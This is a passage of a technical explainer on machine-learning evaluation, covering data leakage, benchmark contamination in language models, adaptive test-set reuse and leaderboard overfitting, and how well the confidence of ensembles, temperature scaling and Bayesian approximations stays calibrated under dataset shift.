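Mistakes like this are a form of leakage, a relationship between inputs and labels that exists only because of how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*.

| Type of leakage | How it happens |
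|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers test the model on its own training data |
| Joint pre-processing | They fill in missing values, or add copies of rare cases, before splitting the data |
| Joint feature selection | They use the test data when choosing the model's input variables |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | An input gives away the label, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure |
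| Temporal leakage | A model meant to forecast trains on data from after the events in its test set |
| Dependent examples | Records of the same patient are in both sets |
| Sampling bias | The test set leaves out part of the population, such as borderline cases of autism |

The last type is dataset shift under another name. Most of the others give the model information that it would not have in use.

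Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that together had found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. Some reviews found problems in nearly every paper they examined, including all 17 on satellite imaging and 156 of 171 on predicting court decisions. The list contains only reviews that found errors, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for science as a whole. Its counts probably understate the total, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

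To see how much leakage can change a conclusion, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex machine learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older method, and only those four had leakage that they could find. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models had no advantage in three of the papers, and in the fourth their advantage in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Nine of the 12 papers also compared models without any measure of uncertainty. One test set contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war, so the reported AUROC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

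### Splitting by group or by time

Researchers can handle dependent examples by splitting the data by group, so that all records of one patient are in the same set. In the hospital example, the test error would then be about 20%. Researchers with little data can use block cross-validation, which divides the groups into blocks and tests on each block after training on the others. Either way, the test set may still contain several scans of each patient, so the error estimate also needs a clustered standard error.

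How to group the data before splitting it depends on the claim. Splitting by patient estimates the error on new patients at the same hospitals, while estimating the error at a new hospital requires splitting by hospital. A random split of scans would be appropriate if the model were only going to read new scans of patients it had trained on. Choosing the right groups can be hard because researchers may not know which records are related. Proteins, for instance, belong to families of similar proteins, and a split that ignores these families can inflate the score.

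Forecasts need a split by time, with training data from before a cut-off date and test data from after it. Suppose a model predicts how many beds a hospital will need each day. After a random split, its training data usually include the days just before and after each test day, so it only has to fill in a gap between known values. In use, it has no data from after the day it predicts. A random split treats the days as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Conformal prediction, a method of constructing prediction intervals, makes the same assumption. A split by time keeps later data out of training, but it tests the model on only one past period, and the next period may differ.

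Researchers have to split the data before any other step, whichever kind of split they use. They should calculate replacements for missing values and select input variables from the training set alone, then use the same replacements and variables in the test set.

### Benchmark questions in the training data

Large language models train on text from much of the public web, which also contains many benchmarks. Test questions can therefore end up in the training data, which is called contamination. This is the duplicate problem on a larger scale. Developers struggle to check so much training data for test questions, and outsiders rarely have access to it.

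*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination in four public base models, language models not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if it was not in the input and the model wrote it out in full with its correct answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. One of the HumanEval problems it reproduced included a typing error from the original task description.

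When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. These losses do not measure how much contamination raised the scores, because a model could have solved some leaked questions without having seen them, so marking them all wrong overcorrects. The strict matching rule also misses questions that a model memorised imperfectly.

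To measure how much leaked test data raises scores, researchers have to control the leak. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on web text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With up to ten copies, the models scored little better than uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores rose sharply. The researchers also reworded the problems or changed the numbers, and retested models that had seen up to 316 copies. These models solved almost none of the altered problems, so the gain came from memorised text. Models this small could hardly solve such problems anyway, and a larger model might learn something more general from the same exposure.

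Rewording does not always remove the effect. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used 2,048 families of programming tasks with four possible answers each, whose right answers depended on arbitrary facts that no model could work out. Singh trained two copies of each model and gave each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks, so every task was tested with and without exposure. Unexposed models scored about 25%, the rate for guessing. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and by 3.2 to 10.3 when the tasks were paraphrased. Here the leaked fact identified the right answer however the question was worded. A good score on a paraphrased benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the original was clean.

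A split by time is more reliable. If the questions are newer than the training data, the model cannot have trained on them. Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, regularly add new questions for this reason.

### Choosing models by their test scores

A test set can lose its value even if its questions stay secret, because the scores carry information about it. Suppose 100 models all have a source accuracy of exactly 90% and make their errors independently. On 10,000 test questions, each model's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of the 100 scores will on average be about 0.75 points above 90% by luck, so a developer who picks that model and reports its score will overstate its accuracy.

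If the developer fixes the list of models before seeing any scores, Hoeffding's inequality can account for testing them all on the same questions. The chance that at least one of *k* scores is off by *t* or more is at most 2*k* exp(−2*nt*²), where *n* is the number of questions. This is *k* times the bound for a single model. For 1,000 models and 10,000 questions, the 95% margin grows only from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

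This argument fails when developers design new models in response to earlier scores, which is called adaptive reuse. Each new model then depends on the test set, so its losses on the test questions are no longer independent draws with the source risk as their mean. An example related to an attack that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described in 2015 shows how large the error can become. A contestant faces 10,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, and reverses all the answers in any set that scores below 50%. The sets are then right about 50.4% of the time on average, and a majority vote among all 1,000 scores about 60% on the test set. On new questions, the same procedure would still be right only half the time. The gap is about ten percentage points, compared with a margin of 2.3 points for 1,000 models fixed in advance.

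When *k* models are tested on the same *n* examples, the worst-case error in their risk estimates grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*) if the models are chosen adaptively, compared with √(log *k* / *n*) if they are fixed in advance. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the guarantee for adaptive reuse no longer usefully limits the error once *k* reaches *n*. Researchers have used popular benchmarks heavily enough to make this a concern.

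In practice, reusing test sets has done much less damage than the worst case allows. Reuse did not explain the accuracy drops that Recht and colleagues found on their rebuilt test sets. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes a study of prediction contests on the site Kaggle that found no significant adaptive overfitting in classification contests.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this effect by training 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they trained a network with 30 random hyperparameter settings, then compared the setting that did best on the test set with the one that did best on a validation set, which is separate labelled data kept for such choices. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy on every benchmark, but the gain was often small compared with the variation from other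 sources, such as how the data were split. In many cases both methods picked the same model, and the ranking of networks hardly changed when all were tuned on the test set. The researchers still considered it unfair to compare a network tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data. Because they drew the 30 settings at random without reference to earlier scores, they measured the effect of selection but not of years of adaptive feedback.

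Researchers have proposed several reasons for the mild results. Blum and Hardt suggested that developers mostly react to clear improvements on the best score so far, and so learn little about the test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to the similarity between models. If two models make nearly the same errors, luck affects both scores in nearly the same way, so it has less influence on which model scores higher. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that overfitting is harder when there are many categories, as in ImageNet, where a random guess is almost never right.

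Blum and Hardt's explanation may not hold for newer leaderboards that rank models on several criteria at once. A model that is not the best overall can still be the best under some weighting of the criteria, so many more submissions produce informative feedback. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that the worst-case number of test examples needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. They also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of systems that each switched at random between two existing models, then combining them by majority vote. When the leaderboard announced only new overall records, the attacker's final system ranked first on the test set but not on held-out questions in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard also revealed the task scores of each system that no earlier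 system had matched or beaten on every task. These were deliberate attacks, and nobody has measured how often ordinary development has the same effect.

The safest remedy is a fresh test set for each final score, but labels are expensive. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a rule for running leaderboards, updates the published best score only when a new model beats it by a clear margin. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes Thresholdout, which compares a model's results on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst sees only the training result. Otherwise the analyst sees the held-out result with random noise added. In both methods the analyst learns less from each query, so the same test set can be reused for more queries.

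## The 2019 benchmark of predictive uncertainty under shift

A fresh, independent test set gives a sound estimate of the source risk, but users cannot tell from it whether the inputs have since changed. They could use the model's confidence as a warning if it fell as fast as accuracy did. For example, if accuracy and average confidence both dropped from 90% to 60% on a new camera's images, users would know to be careful without labelling any of them.

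Researchers had proposed many ways to improve a network's probabilities, but nobody had compared them systematically under dataset shift until 2019, when Yaniv Ovadia, Jasper Snoek and colleagues at Google and DeepMind published *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They tested seven methods on data shifted step by step away from the source distribution, and released their code and the models' predictions. One of the researchers, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, had earlier helped develop deep ensembles, the method that did best overall, so later tests by other groups are a useful check on the result.

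### How each method produces its probabilities

The baseline was a plain network, which applies the softmax to its class scores *z*:

probability of class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / (sum over all classes *j* of exp(*z*ⱼ))

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

probability of class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / (sum over all classes *j* of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*))

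With scores of 4, 2 and 1, the plain softmax gives 84%, 11% and 4%. A temperature of 2 changes these to 63%, 23% and 14%. Temperatures above 1 lower the confidence and temperatures below 1 raise it. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

Developers train the network first, then hold its weights fixed and choose the *T* that minimises the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(probability given to the true label), on a validation set. Guo and colleagues, who proposed this way of calibrating networks, assumed that the training, validation and test data all come from one distribution. Under that assumption, the method cut the ECE of their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013.

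The remaining methods average many predictions. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) explains why a single network may not be enough. The training data barely constrain the scores for an input far from all the training examples, yet the network still computes scores there, and these can be large. Suppose three networks fit the training data equally well in a two-class problem, but score an unfamiliar input at 8, 1 and −3, where a positive score favours class A. Their probabilities for class A are 99.97%, 73% and 5%. The average is 59%, but someone who had trained only the first network would be almost certain of class A.

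In Bayesian statistics this average runs over every possible setting of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A prior distribution says how plausible each setting is before training, and Bayes' rule updates it to a posterior distribution:

posterior probability of the weights ∝ prior probability × probability of the training labels given the weights

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) replaces it with a simpler distribution, in which each weight independently follows a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. *Bayes by Backprop*, the algorithm introduced in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), learns these means and standard deviations by gradient updates, much as ordinary training learns the weights. The quantity to minimise has two parts:

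expected negative log-likelihood of the training labels + divergence between the simpler distribution and the prior

The likelihood term favours weights that fit the data, and the divergence term penalises moving away from the prior. To make a prediction, the computer draws several sets of weights, runs the input through each resulting network and averages the probabilities.

Monte Carlo dropout requires far fewer changes to a standard network. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step. Developers normally stop using it after training, but Gal and Ghahramani kept it on, ran the same input through the network many times with different units switched off each time, and averaged the results. They showed that training with dropout is mathematically equivalent to fitting an approximate posterior for a certain Bayesian model. Lakshminarayanan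 and two colleagues questioned this Bayesian interpretation. They argued that a sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas developers often set the dropout rate without reference to the data. They thought it more natural to see dropout as an average over many networks that share weights.

That view led them to average separate networks. In Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, each network trains on the full training set but starts from different random weights and processes the examples in a different order. Giving each network a random resample of the data, as older ensemble methods do, made the results worse because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7%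 with ten.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested last-layer variants, which apply dropout or variational inference only to the network's final layer, so the rest of the network needs to run only once per input. The table compares the resources all seven methods need when each averages *k* predictions.

| Method | What varies between the averaged predictions | Computation per input | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
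| Plain softmax | Nothing | One run | One network |
| Temperature scaling | Nothing | One run | One network |
| Dropout | Which units are off | *k* runs | One network |
| SVI | Random draws of the weights | *k* runs | Twice one network |
| Last-layer dropout | Which inputs to the last layer are off | One run, plus *k* − 1 runs of the last layer | One network |
| Last-layer SVI | Random draws of the last layer's weights | One run, plus *k* − 1 runs of the last layer | One network and a second last layer |
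| Deep ensemble | The whole network | *k* runs | *k* networks |

### The datasets and shifts

The benchmark covered images, text, advertising records and DNA. In some tests, the shifted inputs still belong to classes the model was trained on, so accuracy and calibration can be measured. In others, the inputs belong to none of those classes, so every prediction is wrong and the best a model can do is assign it low confidence.

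| Source data | Model | Shift | Inputs from no known class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | LeNet, a small network | Rotated digits, or digits moved sideways | Letters |
| CIFAR-10 | 20-layer network | 16 corruptions at 5 strengths | Photographs of house numbers |
| ImageNet | 50-layer network | The same corruptions | – |
| Newsgroup posts on 10 topics | Small recurrent network | – | Posts on 10 other topics, and unrelated text |
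| 37 million ad records from the company Criteo | Network with three hidden layers | Randomised categories | – |
| DNA from 10 classes of bacteria | Convolutional network | – | DNA from 60 other classes |

The image corruptions came from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced programs that add noise, blur, bad weather or digital damage such as pixelation to existing test images. Each type of corruption has five strengths, and some, such as fog, vary from image to image. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types, which gave them 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

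Each advertising record has 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and the model predicts whether the user clicked. To create a shift, the researchers replaced each categorical value with a random one at a given probability, which they then raised to make the shift larger. This roughly imitates a live service in which categories appear and disappear over time.

The ensembles had ten networks, while dropout and SVI averaged 128 predictions per image on CIFAR-10. The researchers tuned every method's settings on source validation data for all datasets except ImageNet.

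### Results on corrupted images

Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the corruptions got stronger. The table summarises the 80 corrupted versions of each test set. A method's ECE was above the upper quartile on a quarter of those versions. The researchers could not get full SVI to work on ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median ECE | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | CIFAR-10: median Brier score | ImageNet: median ECE | ImageNet: upper quartile | ImageNet: median Brier score |
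|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 |
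| Last-layer SVI | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.431 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.766 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cuts the plain network's median calibration error by more than half. But on the hardest quarter of the corruptions, the gap between confidence and accuracy is still 18 percentage points or more. On ImageNet, the correction is small throughout. A team that checked its temperature-scaled model only on source data would see a very low ECE and no sign of the error that remains under shift.

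Deep ensembles had the lowest upper quartiles and the best Brier scores on both datasets. On ImageNet, their upper quartile was about a third of the plain network's. But on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the ensemble's average gap was still 11 points or more.

Dropout's results depend on the measure. On CIFAR-10, it had the lowest median ECE, but its upper quartile was almost the same as that of temperature scaling. On ImageNet, it had a much lower ECE than temperature scaling but a worse Brier score, so its probabilities matched its accuracy better but were less useful for telling the classes apart.

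Ovadia and colleagues wrote that the last-layer variants did worse than the plain network on shifted images, but the quartiles they reported are more mixed. Last-layer dropout had slightly worse ECE than the plain network on CIFAR-10, but did about as well as temperature scaling on ImageNet. Last-layer SVI gave little or no improvement on either dataset.

To test whether an ensemble of ten networks did better because it has ten times as many weights as a single network, the researchers doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated on medium and strong corruptions. Most of the ensemble's gain came from the first five networks, though ensembles of up to 50 still improved a little.

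### Ad clicks, text and genomes

On the advertising data, temperature scaling did worse than no correction. The table gives medians over the shifted versions, and its Brier scores sum the squared errors for "click" and "no click". For comparison, the last row gives a calculated score for a model that ignores its inputs and always predicts a 25% chance of a click. About 25% of the records are clicks, so this model would score 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375.

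| Method | Median ECE | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.097 | 0.385 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.391 |
| Dropout | 0.085 | 0.373 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.100 | 0.366 |
| SVI | 0.254 | 0.512 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.100 | 0.379 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.127 | 0.396 |
| The overall click rate for every ad | 0 | 0.375 |

At the median, the plain and temperature-scaled networks did worse than this constant guess, and the ensemble did only slightly better. At the upper quartile, all seven methods did worse, with Brier scores of 0.393 or more, so a company whose categories had changed this much would get better probabilities from the average click rate than from any of the models.

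Temperature scaling probably failed because the fitted temperature was below 1. If the plain network was slightly underconfident on source data, the best correction there would push all its probabilities towards 0 or 1, including those on shifted data that were already too extreme. SVI failed outright, with the same scores at all three quartiles. Those scores are close to the 0.25 and 0.50 that a model would get by always predicting "no click" with complete certainty.

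The ensemble's ECE was no better than the plain network's, but it had the best median Brier score of all the methods. Its lead generally grew with the shift, but dropout had a better Brier score once more than 60% of the categorical values were random.

In the newsgroup test, the plain network classified posts on its ten known topics with 95.5% accuracy. Ensembles were the only method that consistently became less certain on posts about the other ten topics. Temperature scaling hardly changed its certainty on them. Both last-layer variants gave high confidence to more wrong answers than the plain network did, particularly on the unrelated text.

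The genome test was harder still. The classifiers were right about 80% of the time on the ten classes they knew. When the researchers mixed in DNA from unknown classes, even the ensemble was right less than 65% of the time on predictions made with at least 90% confidence. The exact figure depends on the mix, because every answer about an unknown class counts as an error, but more than a third of the predictions a 90% confidence threshold accepts can be wrong.

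### Why one temperature cannot follow a shift

A two-class network might often give its preferred class a score of 4 relative to the other, which the plain softmax turns into 98% confidence. If such predictions are right 88% of the time on source data, a temperature of 2 calibrates them perfectly by halving the score to 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence. If the camera lens then gets dirty, the network might still produce scores of 4 but be right only 62% of the time. The corrected confidence would remain at 88%, which is 26 points too high. Matching the new accuracy would require a temperature of about 8, and finding that value would need labelled pictures from the dirty camera.

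Temperature scaling helped in this example, since the gap would have been 36 points without it. It corrects the overconfidence on source data but not the overconfidence that the shift adds. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where temperature scaling removed a substantial part, but not all, of the error at the upper quartile.

Labels from the shifted data do not solve the problem if several shifts occur together. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) fitted one temperature to labelled data pooled from 76 versions of ImageNet (the clean images, plus 15 corruptions at five strengths). Calibration looked good on the pool but much worse on individual versions, because overconfidence on heavily damaged images can cancel underconfidence on clean ones when the data are pooled. For one network, the average ECE on individual versions was 6.9% without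 correction and 7.0% with the shared temperature. Ovadia and colleagues avoided this cancellation by calculating a separate ECE for each corrupted version.

Yu and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each version, then trained a linear regression to predict the right temperature from the network's internal representation of an image. They also tried this on microscope images of cells, where each laboratory experiment has its own distribution. They calibrated on four experiments and tested on 14 others. The average ECE of a 50-layer network was 26.2% without correction, 13.8% with one temperature and 5.3% with predicted temperatures. The method can raise the temperature for a damaged image because it was fitted to labelled images with similar damage. It would fail, as a fixed temperature would, under a new kind of shift that the internal representation does not reflect.

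### What averaging corrects

Averaging has a guaranteed benefit for the Brier score. Let *p* be one network's probability for a class, *p̄* the average over the ensemble, and *y* the outcome, 1 or 0. Then

average of (*p* − *y*)² = (*p̄* − *y*)² + average of (*p* − *p̄*)²

The left side is the networks' average Brier score, and the first term on the right is the ensemble's. The last term is the variance of the networks' predictions, which cannot be negative, so the ensemble's score is never worse than the networks' average. Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 95%, 60% and 10% to a wrong class. Their average score is 0.424. The ensemble assigns 55% and scores 0.303. The variance is 0.122, which equals the difference between the two scores before rounding.

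If all three networks had given the wrong class a probability of 95%, the ensemble would have too. Averaging removes only the errors on which the networks differ. The members of a deep ensemble share a design and training data, so they tend to learn the same misleading patterns and fail together when a shift breaks those patterns.

There is no such guarantee for calibration. An ensemble's confidence in its prediction can never exceed the average confidence of its members, because averaging lowers the top probability when members prefer different classes. This brings confidence closer to accuracy when the members are overconfident, as most networks are under shift, but it makes well-calibrated networks underconfident.

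Ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, and this was the usual explanation for the success of ensembles. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) grouped images by how uncertain the individual networks were on average. Within a group, the networks disagreed about as much on source images as on shifted ones. Disagreement was higher on shifted data overall because the individual networks were uncertain about more of the images, so it gave no evidence of shift beyond what their own uncertainty already provided.

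Abe and colleagues also plotted the scores of ensembles on shifted data against their scores on source data. The ensembles followed the same trend as single networks in both accuracy and Brier score, so their advantage after the shift was about what their source scores predicted. One ensemble of four networks had the same Brier score as a single, much wider network, both on CIFAR-10 and on the test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, and the two improved on the original network for largely the same images. The 2019 benchmark found that doubling a network's width did not help, but the two studies used different networks and widened them by different amounts, so they can both be right. Abe and colleagues still regarded ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, because training one large network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

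### How far the rankings carry over

The MNIST results alone would give a misleading picture of SVI. It had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits but by far the best Brier scores on strongly rotated or shifted ones, because its confidence fell the most. It was behind the ensemble on CIFAR-10, its performance collapsed on the advertising data, and the researchers could not make it work well on ImageNet or with the recurrent text network. Even for CIFAR-10, they had to apply variational inference to only one layer in each block of the network, remove a standard component called batch normalisation, and tune the starting values carefully.

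The methods ranked differently again on inputs that belonged to none of the training classes. When the CIFAR-10 models were tested on photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling spread its probabilities most evenly over the classes, as is desirable for such inputs, although it was far from the best method on corrupted images. Most methods trained on digits gave high-confidence predictions for letters. Similarly, in Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a dropout network trained on digits has very low uncertainty about some pictures of clothing.

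The choice of calibration measure can also change the ranking. On the advertising data, the ensemble was better than the other methods over most of the range by the reliability part of the Brier score, yet only in the middle by ECE. Unlike ECE, reliability squares the calibration gap, so large gaps count for more. A model that is 10 points overconfident on every prediction has an ECE of 0.10 and a reliability of 0.01. One that is 40 points overconfident on a quarter of its predictions and perfectly calibrated on the rest has the same ECE but a reliability of 0.04. Reliability is therefore the better measure for someone concerned mainly about large errors in confidence.

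All the networks are small or old by current standards, and newer ones differ in how accurate their confidence remains under shift. The corruptions are also artificial. The quartiles give heavy snow and slight blur equal weight, although a real camera's images might often have one and never the other. An upper quartile of 0.053 can therefore be used to compare methods on these 80 test sets, but not to predict how far off a hospital model's confidence will be after a change of scanner.

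Later tests on natural shifts support the advantage of ensembles for images. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* covered eight tasks, with shifts such as new mammography scanners, different tissue stains and new locations for wildlife cameras. Ensembles of only three networks were better calibrated on the shifted data than their members, with every calibration method the researchers tried. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted data than applying it to the finished ensemble, but often higher ECE on source data. This is probably because averaging calibrated networks produces an underconfident ensemble, and the overconfidence that comes with the shift partly offsets this underconfidence.

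The evidence that ensembles help is weaker for text. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) tested ensembles of Bayesian approximations, such as dropout and SVI, on realistic shifts. The ensembles were nearly always less overconfident than single approximations, but not always better calibrated. For text classifiers that use the transformer, the design behind current language models, an ensemble was almost never better calibrated than a single approximation of the same kind.

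## Calibration of newer vision and language models under shift

The image classifiers in the 2019 benchmark were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, and each was trained only on data for its own task. Developers have since adopted other designs and pretraining, in which a model learns from a large, general dataset before it is adapted to a task. Both changes could affect how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy under shift.

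### Image models after 2019

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families on 79 datasets. Two of the newer families, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, use no convolutions. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and process them with the transformer design from language models, while MLP-Mixer uses only fully connected layers. The shifted data included corrupted ImageNet pictures, the test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, drawings and sculptures of ImageNet categories, and photographs chosen because an older network had misclassified them.

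Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer were among the most accurate and best calibrated models, both before and after temperature scaling. Stronger corruptions generally raised the ECE of every family, but more slowly for these two. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. Minderer and colleagues concluded that for some recent families, the loss of accuracy under shift probably matters more in practice than the loss of calibration.

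This weakens the idea, suggested by Guo and colleagues' comparison, that larger and more accurate networks are worse calibrated. Calibration error still grew with the shift, so the main finding of the 2019 benchmark holds. The 2019 and 2021 studies compared different things, which is why their results seem to conflict on whether good calibration on source data predicts good calibration under shift. The 2019 study compared methods applied to one network, and temperature scaling lost much of its benefit under shift. The 2021 study compared architectures, and those that were best calibrated on source data were usually also best calibrated on shifted data.

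ECE can be misleading in such comparisons. When a bin holds few images, its accuracy differs from its confidence by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero. This bias is smaller for accurate models. Minderer and colleagues found that, in one family, more accurate models had either lower or higher ECE depending on the number of bins. They therefore checked their comparison of families with the Brier score, which gave similar results.

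*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and found that they were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where earlier networks had been overconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 against 0.038. On the rebuilt test set, ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older ones.

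A shift can improve the calibration of an underconfident model. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%. A shift lowers its accuracy to 70% but its confidence only to 67%, so the gap shrinks from nine points to three. If the developers had first raised its confidence to 86% to match its accuracy on the source data, its confidence after the same shift might be 76%, six points too high. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling had this effect on EVA, raising its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 on the two strongest levels of corruption. A low ECE on shifted data can thus come from two errors that happen to cancel, and they may no longer cancel under a larger shift.

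### Satellite images under cloud

ImageNet pictures come from the web, as does much of the data used to pretrain newer models, so satellite images are a harder test. Developers pretrain geospatial foundation models on satellite or aerial images so that users can adapt them to many tasks, such as classifying land use. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) examined 152 papers on such models and found none that reported a calibration measure.

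They then tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. Eight had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on everyday photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier on the features for each of four datasets. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five strengths. Average accuracy fell from 84% to 34% at the third level of cloud, and to 15% at the fifth, which covers the whole image. Accuracy is bound to fall when cloud hides the land, but a calibrated model would give low confidence. Nearly all of these models became more overconfident as the cloud thickened.

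| Pretraining data | ECE, clean images | ECE, third level of cloud | The same after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Temperature scaling probably did nothing here because the classifiers were already well calibrated on the clean images used to fit it, so the fitted temperature was close to 1.

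Ensembles of five classifiers partly helped at the third level of cloud, but large errors remained. With the Prithvi encoder, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at that level but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. These ensembles were much weaker than those of 2019 because all five members shared an encoder and differed only in the final linear layer.

The third method replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that keeps a distribution over many possible functions instead of choosing one. Under heavy cloud, it roughly halved the signed calibration error (average confidence minus accuracy), with similar accuracy. But on clean images it tripled the ECE, from about 0.036 to 0.108, so some of the improvement under cloud may come from lower confidence on all images. The corruptions were artificial and the encoders frozen, so the results may differ for real weather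 or retrained encoders.

### Adjusting confidence to the familiarity of the input

Density-aware calibration bases its correction on how common an input's features were in the training data, whereas a single temperature applies the same correction to a clear image and a cloudy one. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) applied density-aware calibration to detectors that locate cars, pedestrians and other objects around a self-driving car.

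For each object it proposes, such a detector computes a list of features. The researchers fitted a density model to the features of correctly detected objects in the training data. For a new object they compute *d*, the logarithm of its density on a standardised scale, which is zero for an object of average familiarity and negative for an unfamiliar one. Its temperature is then

*T* × (1 + *γ* tanh(*s* × *d*))

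where *T* is the ordinary temperature and *s* controls how strongly familiarity affects it. The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the temperature stays between *T*(1 − *γ*) and *T*(1 + *γ*) however strange the object is. With *T* = 1.5 and *γ* = 0.5, for example, a score of 2 becomes a confidence of 79% for an object of average familiarity and falls to about 71% at most for a very unfamiliar one. The researchers fitted all these settings on source data.

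They also made a density-aware version of isotonic regression, which replaces confidences with observed success rates without reversing their order. The table gives the camera-based detector's calibration error in percentage points. This error measures the gap between confidence and the share of detections that match a real object. Each type of object has its own calibrator. For the last column, the researchers trained and calibrated the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore.

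| Calibration | Source data | Corrupted data | Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 8.5 |
| Density-aware temperature scaling | 5.8 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Density-aware isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

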